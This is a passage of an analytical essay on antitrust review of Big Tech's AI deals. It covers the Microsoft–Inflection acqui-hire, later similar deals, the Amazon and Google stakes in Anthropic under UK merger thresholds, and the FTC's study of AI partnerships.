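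The theory could also condemn combinations that benefit consumers. *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, argued that the Inflection deal increased competition. Developers gained access to Inflection's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft was also building its own large model, MAI-1, reportedly without using Inflection's work. Microsoft therefore appears to have kept up its own efforts, which counts against treating the deal as a reverse killer acquisition. ITIF's claim that competition between the two companies was unaffected is less convincing, because Inflection had lost almost its whole team and by August 2024 was limiting how much free users could talk to Pi.

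Caffarra mentions the efficiency argument only as something antitrust economists traditionally say, and she gives no method for weighing efficiencies against harm. The rebuttable presumption in her 2020 paper allowed the buyer to show how consumers would gain. The 2024 theory would be easier to defend if it included a similar step.

Critics also doubt that authorities can predict this kind of harm. *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026), a draft paper, argues that the evidence available when a technology deal is proposed is not enough to establish the harms that US guidelines describe. It contrasts merger review with monopolisation cases, where a court can look at what a company has done. Barnett (2026) calls such intervention in generative AI "precrime antitrust". Caffarra thinks that waiting for a record of actual harm would repeat the mistake authorities made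 with the last generation of platforms.

Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, suggests looking at indirect evidence of harm, such as whether the licence is exclusive, whether investors receive a premium, how similar the two companies' products are and whether the start-up's product disappears. In Inflection's case, most of this evidence points away from harm. The licence was non-exclusive, investors made only a modest return on a company once valued at $4 billion, and Pi stayed online. The main sign of possible harm is that Pi and Copilot were both general-purpose consumer chatbots.

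Caffarra accepts that her approach might amount to "exceptionalism", but argues that "Big Tech does deserve differential treatment given its past form". A company's record is evidence of how it is likely to behave, and the law already imposes special duties on the largest platforms, such as the reporting duty in the Digital Markets Act. But past conduct in search or social media doesn't show that a particular AI deal is harmful. That record is a better reason to make these companies justify their deals than to assume the deals are harmful.

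Even if an authority proved harm, it would need a remedy, and it can hardly order people back to their old employer. Becker, Bien and Doganoglu (2025), in *Microsoft/Inflection*, suggest that Microsoft could have been required to assign some of the former Inflection staff to a competitor for a fee, perhaps for three years, or to license the technology those staff later developed. They also want authorities to consider the labour market. A company that removes a rival employer may later be able to pay specialists less, even if the first people it hires get a large pay rise.

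### Later acqui-hires and the authorities' response

Other companies soon made similar deals. Haekens describes four of them.

| Deal | Who moved | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Co-founders and two-thirds of the employees | $25 million for a licence; at least $330 million in total |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and 30 of 130 employees | $2.7 billion |
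| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Chief executive and a few top researchers | $14 billion, for a 49% stake |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Founders and core technical team | $2.4 billion |

Haekens also cites a 2024 New York Times report in which people involved in such deals said that avoiding regulatory scrutiny was one motive. This supports Caffarra's account more directly than the timing she relied on. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* disputes the assumption that companies design these deals to evade review, and argues that existing merger rules can deal with any that are harmful. Speed is another possible motive, since companies can complete a hiring deal within weeks.

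Brazil has gone furthest in using its existing powers. In May 2026 its competition authority, CADE, used its power to call in smaller transactions to make Microsoft and Inflection notify their deal, which fell below the turnover thresholds. It dropped its case on Google and Character.AI, partly because of the time that had passed, but opened investigations into Google's deals with Windsurf and Hume AI, another start-up. In July it cleared the Inflection deal without conditions (Baumert, 2026, *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*). Brazil and the UK both treated the hiring as reviewable and found no harm.

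The EU gap has narrowed unevenly. Some member states have changed their laws, or announced plans to, so that they can call in smaller deals or apply thresholds that don't depend on turnover, according to Crowell & Moring's *How Illumina/Grail Is Affecting EU Merger Control 1 Year On*. A country with such a power can also refer a deal to the Commission. The EU's General Court confirmed that a country with no merger control can do so too, in a case about two Luxembourg drinks companies, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The EU's own turnover thresholds have not changed.

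Authorities in Europe can also challenge some completed deals as an abuse of dominance, under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in Towercast. Becker and colleagues think this could become an important tool against acqui-hires. Haekens is more doubtful, because the authority must show that only companies whose behaviour depends on the dominant company remain in the market. That would be hard to prove, since the largest AI companies still compete with each other.

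In the US, the FTC began examining the Inflection deal in June 2024 and had not announced a result by March 2025. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has since said the agency will investigate acqui-hires to make sure companies aren't using them to get around merger review. But Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more permissive climate for technology deals in the first half of 2026, when a federal court also struck down expanded filing requirements.

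One US inquiry comes close to Caffarra's theory of harm, although it concerns an ordinary acquisition. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would give the chipmaker control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

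## Amazon, Google and Anthropic: minority stakes and size thresholds

Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic without receiving voting shares, and Anthropic kept its staff and products. Of the transactions Caffarra discusses, these deals look most like ordinary financial investments, except that both investors also sell Anthropic computing power and develop competing models.

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It received convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case non-voting shares. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's AI chips for its future models and to help develop later versions. It also committed long-term to offering its models on Bedrock, Amazon's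 platform for business customers, and licensed them for use in Amazon's products. None of these arrangements was exclusive. Amazon also gained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues.

Google's deal looks similar. Google bought non-voting shares in several steps, lent money through convertible notes, supplied computing power and offered Anthropic's models on its Vertex AI platform. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave it consultation rights like Amazon's. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) omits the sums and the size of the stake for confidentiality, but Verdict reports that Google committed $2 billion in 2023.

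Caffarra wrote far less about Google's stake than about Amazon's. Her February 2024 article mentions Google's stake only in a list of the company's interests in AI start-ups and among the deals the FTC was studying. Her October chapter for the AI Now Institute discusses Amazon's investment but not Google's, on which the CMA had not yet ruled.

### What the CMA decided

The CMA closed the Amazon case on 27 September 2024 because the deal was too small under UK law. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also applied the share of supply test, using various descriptions of goods and services and ways of measuring them, but found no basis on which the two companies reached 25%. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, which Amazon had consistently denied, but it said that cloud contracts and consultation rights could contribute to such influence.

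The trade association CCIA (2024), whose members include Amazon and Google, had told the CMA in May that a 25% share was implausible. It said Amazon and Anthropic appeared to overlap only in developing foundation models, where the CMA itself had identified over 300 competitors. That count is weak evidence about shares, since most of the 300 could be tiny. A better explanation is that Amazon's strength lay in cloud services, which Anthropic did not sell. The share of supply test covers only goods or services that both companies supply, and the deal must increase their combined share.

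Caffarra cites the Amazon decision as an example of "clever lawyering" defeating the authorities, but the deal's design did not stop the CMA. The turnover and share of supply tests apply in the same way to a full takeover, so the CMA could not have reviewed the deal even if Amazon had bought all of Anthropic. Amazon's lack of votes would have mattered only at the next stage, which the CMA never reached. Caffarra's account fits US law better, because US filing rules cover voting shares and Amazon's notes convert only into non-voting ones.

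Caffarra pairs the Amazon case with Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French model developer, and complains that the CMA "simply threw in the towel". The two decisions rest on different grounds. In the Mistral case, the CMA did examine Microsoft's influence and found little. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds convertible into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. It had no board seat or veto, supplied a modest part of Mistral's computing power, and distributed Mistral's models non-exclusively. Amazon invested almost 250 times as much in Anthropic.

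Others thought the CMA had done too much in the Mistral case. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* calls the grounds for suspicion "threadbare at best". The CMA had said that a cloud or distribution contract could confer material influence if it made the developer dependent enough. MLex argues that this test is so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer.

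The Google decision is the most informative of the three, because the CMA examined material influence in a deal worth billions. It invited comments in the summer of 2024, opened its formal inquiry on 24 October and ruled on 19 November, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). It found that Google did not have material influence. Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, and the contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for anything. Google had consultation rights, but other investors held the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

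Part of this reasoning is that Google could not easily steer Anthropic because Anthropic also got computing power, distribution and money from Amazon. Having both investors protects Anthropic from either one acting alone, but it does not make it independent of the large cloud companies as a group. The CMA assessed each partnership separately, so neither decision addresses what happens when two of the largest cloud companies both hold stakes in the same potential challenger.

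### Amazon's investment under the 2025 thresholds

The new UK thresholds apply only to deals completed after 1 January 2025, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) explains, so they could not be used to reopen Amazon's original investment. Applying them to that investment still shows how much the law has changed. The figures in the table come from the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*.

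| Test | Threshold since January 2025 | Result for Amazon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target has UK turnover above £100 million | Fails, because Anthropic was below even the old £70 million |
| Share of supply | The two together supply at least 25% of something in the UK, the deal increases that share, and one of them has UK turnover above £10 million | Fails, because the CMA found no 25% share |
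| Hybrid | One party supplies at least 33% of something in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a UK link | Probably passes |

Amazon would easily pass the turnover part of the hybrid test. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025). AWS, one of the two largest providers, would need only about 3.3% of that to reach £350 million. Anthropic would meet the UK link requirement because it already had customers there.

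It is less certain that Amazon has the required 33% share. The CMA estimated that AWS had 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure, such as processing and storage, in 2024. That range includes the threshold, but the estimate covers the European Economic Area as well as the UK. However, the CMA also has wide discretion over what to count under this test, and its guidance allows it to choose an input that the other company needs. It could probably define a category in which Amazon has at least 33%.

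Amazon's position in cloud services gave the CMA no grounds to review the deal in 2024, but under the hybrid test it would be the main reason the CMA could do so. Parliament had already passed the test when Caffarra's chapter appeared in October 2024, but it was not yet in force.

Passing a size test would only be the start. The CMA would still have to show three things:

- **Material influence.** Amazon would need a way to turn Anthropic's dependence into influence over its strategy, such as a threat to withdraw computing power that Anthropic could not readily get elsewhere. The case would be stronger than the one against Google, because Amazon was the primary cloud provider, but Anthropic could still turn to Google.
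- **Timing.** The four-month limit would apply, but the CMA can treat steps within a two-year period as if they all happened on the date of the last one, so it could group Amazon's two payments, which were six months apart. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI in 2019 and 2023 were too far apart for that.
- **Harm to competition.** The CMA would need a theory of harm, and the size tests do not provide one.

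The CMA might also choose not to act, because developers sell foundation models worldwide. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the CMA considers the hybrid test when it screens deals, but gives priority to those with distinct UK effects and lets other authorities lead on global markets. The UK government's plans to change the share of supply test also cover material influence, according to Ashurst, another law firm.

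The new thresholds would not have changed the Google decision, because the CMA found no material influence there. They fix the problem of size, but an investor can still avoid review by staying below material influence.

### The FTC's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask for the contracts without first settling any of these questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions and hand over documents for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent these orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. This power does not depend on votes, turnover or time limits, so the devices that Caffarra describes do not protect companies from it.

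Caffarra welcomed the FTC's study as an important step to "lift the lid" on the partnerships. Her article of 7 February gives the date of the announcement as "February 26", but the FTC announced the study at its Tech Summit on 25 January.

FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The AI developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, so some of it came back to the investor as revenue. Staff warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information.

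This supports Caffarra's concerns about early access and dependence. But the staff described what could happen and did not conclude that any of the partnerships had broken the law. The FTC cannot block or unwind a deal through a study like this; it would have to bring a case.

### Caffarra's remedies and the replies

Caffarra's mildest remedy is regular disclosure of all such partnerships, and the Google case is good evidence for it. The CMA first learned of Google's rights under the side letter in April 2024, about 18 months after the letter's first version, and only because it was investigating Amazon.

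For deals that turn out to be mergers in substance, Caffarra proposes duties to deal with rivals without discrimination, or rules against margin squeezes, in which a supplier charges rivals so much for an input that they cannot compete with the supplier's own product. She also considers treating foundation models, or some of their inputs, as "common carriers" that must serve all customers on equal terms.

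A duty to offer Anthropic's models to rival cloud companies would change little, because both Amazon and Google already distribute them. A duty on Amazon and Google to supply computing power to other developers on equal terms could matter more. But the CMA could impose either duty through merger control only if it first established jurisdiction, so these remedies would need other legal powers. Caffarra doubted that such rules would arrive in time to disperse the largest companies' power.

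The UK's experience with cloud services partly supports that doubt. In July 2025, after an investigation begun in 2023, a CMA inquiry group found that Microsoft and AWS had significant market power. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies a special status that would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. The CMA later accepted voluntary commitments to address its concerns about the cloud market, according to the law firm Steptoe.

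Caffarra went much further in her March 2024 interview with The Capitol Forum. Discussing Microsoft's investment in Mistral, she said authorities should simply tell large technology companies "don't", and that start-ups should raise money by selling shares to the public or through other funding rounds.

The usual reply is that AI start-ups need more capital and computing power than anyone else will give them. After the Mistral decision, Microsoft said that investment and partnership were essential to new AI companies (Fortune, 2024). Caffarra's own evidence partly supports this. She notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested far more in AI in 2023 than all venture capital funds did. She treats this as a sign that they are entrenching themselves, but it also suggests that other investors could not have quickly filled the gap left by a ban.

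But the need for money doesn't explain every term of these deals. A start-up can buy computing power from a company that owns no part of it, and its need for capital doesn't require a cloud company to have the right to advise a competitor's management. An authority could allow the investment but forbid the consultation rights and the sharing of confidential information. Caffarra doesn't discuss this option, which would address her concern about early access without blocking the investment.

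The other main reply is that the Anthropic deals were not exclusive. This is a strong point against the claim that either investor controlled Anthropic. The CMA relied on it in the Google case, but added that a non-exclusive supplier can still have material influence. Caffarra expected economists to defend the companies by arguing that a developer must get its computing power in large blocks from a single source. The lack of exclusivity weakens that defence too, because Anthropic bought from both Amazon and Google in 2023.

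### Did the investors hold Anthropic back?

Caffarra forecast that an investor could keep its partner from becoming a competitive threat and might slow its own work.

Anthropic's record counts against the first part of this forecast. The company released several generations of models in 2024, and by November the CMA had described Claude and Google's Gemini as two of the leading foundation models. Anthropic and Google also competed in chatbots and in selling access to their models. In late 2026 Anthropic's models are still among the strongest, alongside those of Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, the kind of funding Caffarra recommended.

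The second part is harder to test. After investing in Anthropic, Google launched Gemini in December 2023 and kept expanding it. Amazon continued to develop its own Titan models, but an outsider cannot tell whether it would have invested more in them without a stake in Anthropic. Reverse killer acquisitions are hard to assess for the same reason.

Caffarra's chapter also contains a different version of the forecast, borrowed from Cecilia Rikap, in which cloud companies neutralise start-ups by getting them to build and run their technology on the investor's cloud. Anthropic's success as a model developer is consistent with this, because it needs more computing power as its models attract more customers, and in 2023 and 2024 it relied on Amazon and Google for much of that power. Anthropic was also helping Amazon improve its chips.

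The CMA's cloud investigation offers limited support for this version. The CMA counted partnerships with model developers among the strengths of Microsoft, AWS and Google in AI-related cloud services. But it also found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers, and that access to AI models brought in a relatively small part of their revenue. The published merger decisions do not show how dependent Anthropic was on each investor, because the CMA redacted the percentages of computing power that Anthropic bought from Amazon and Google.
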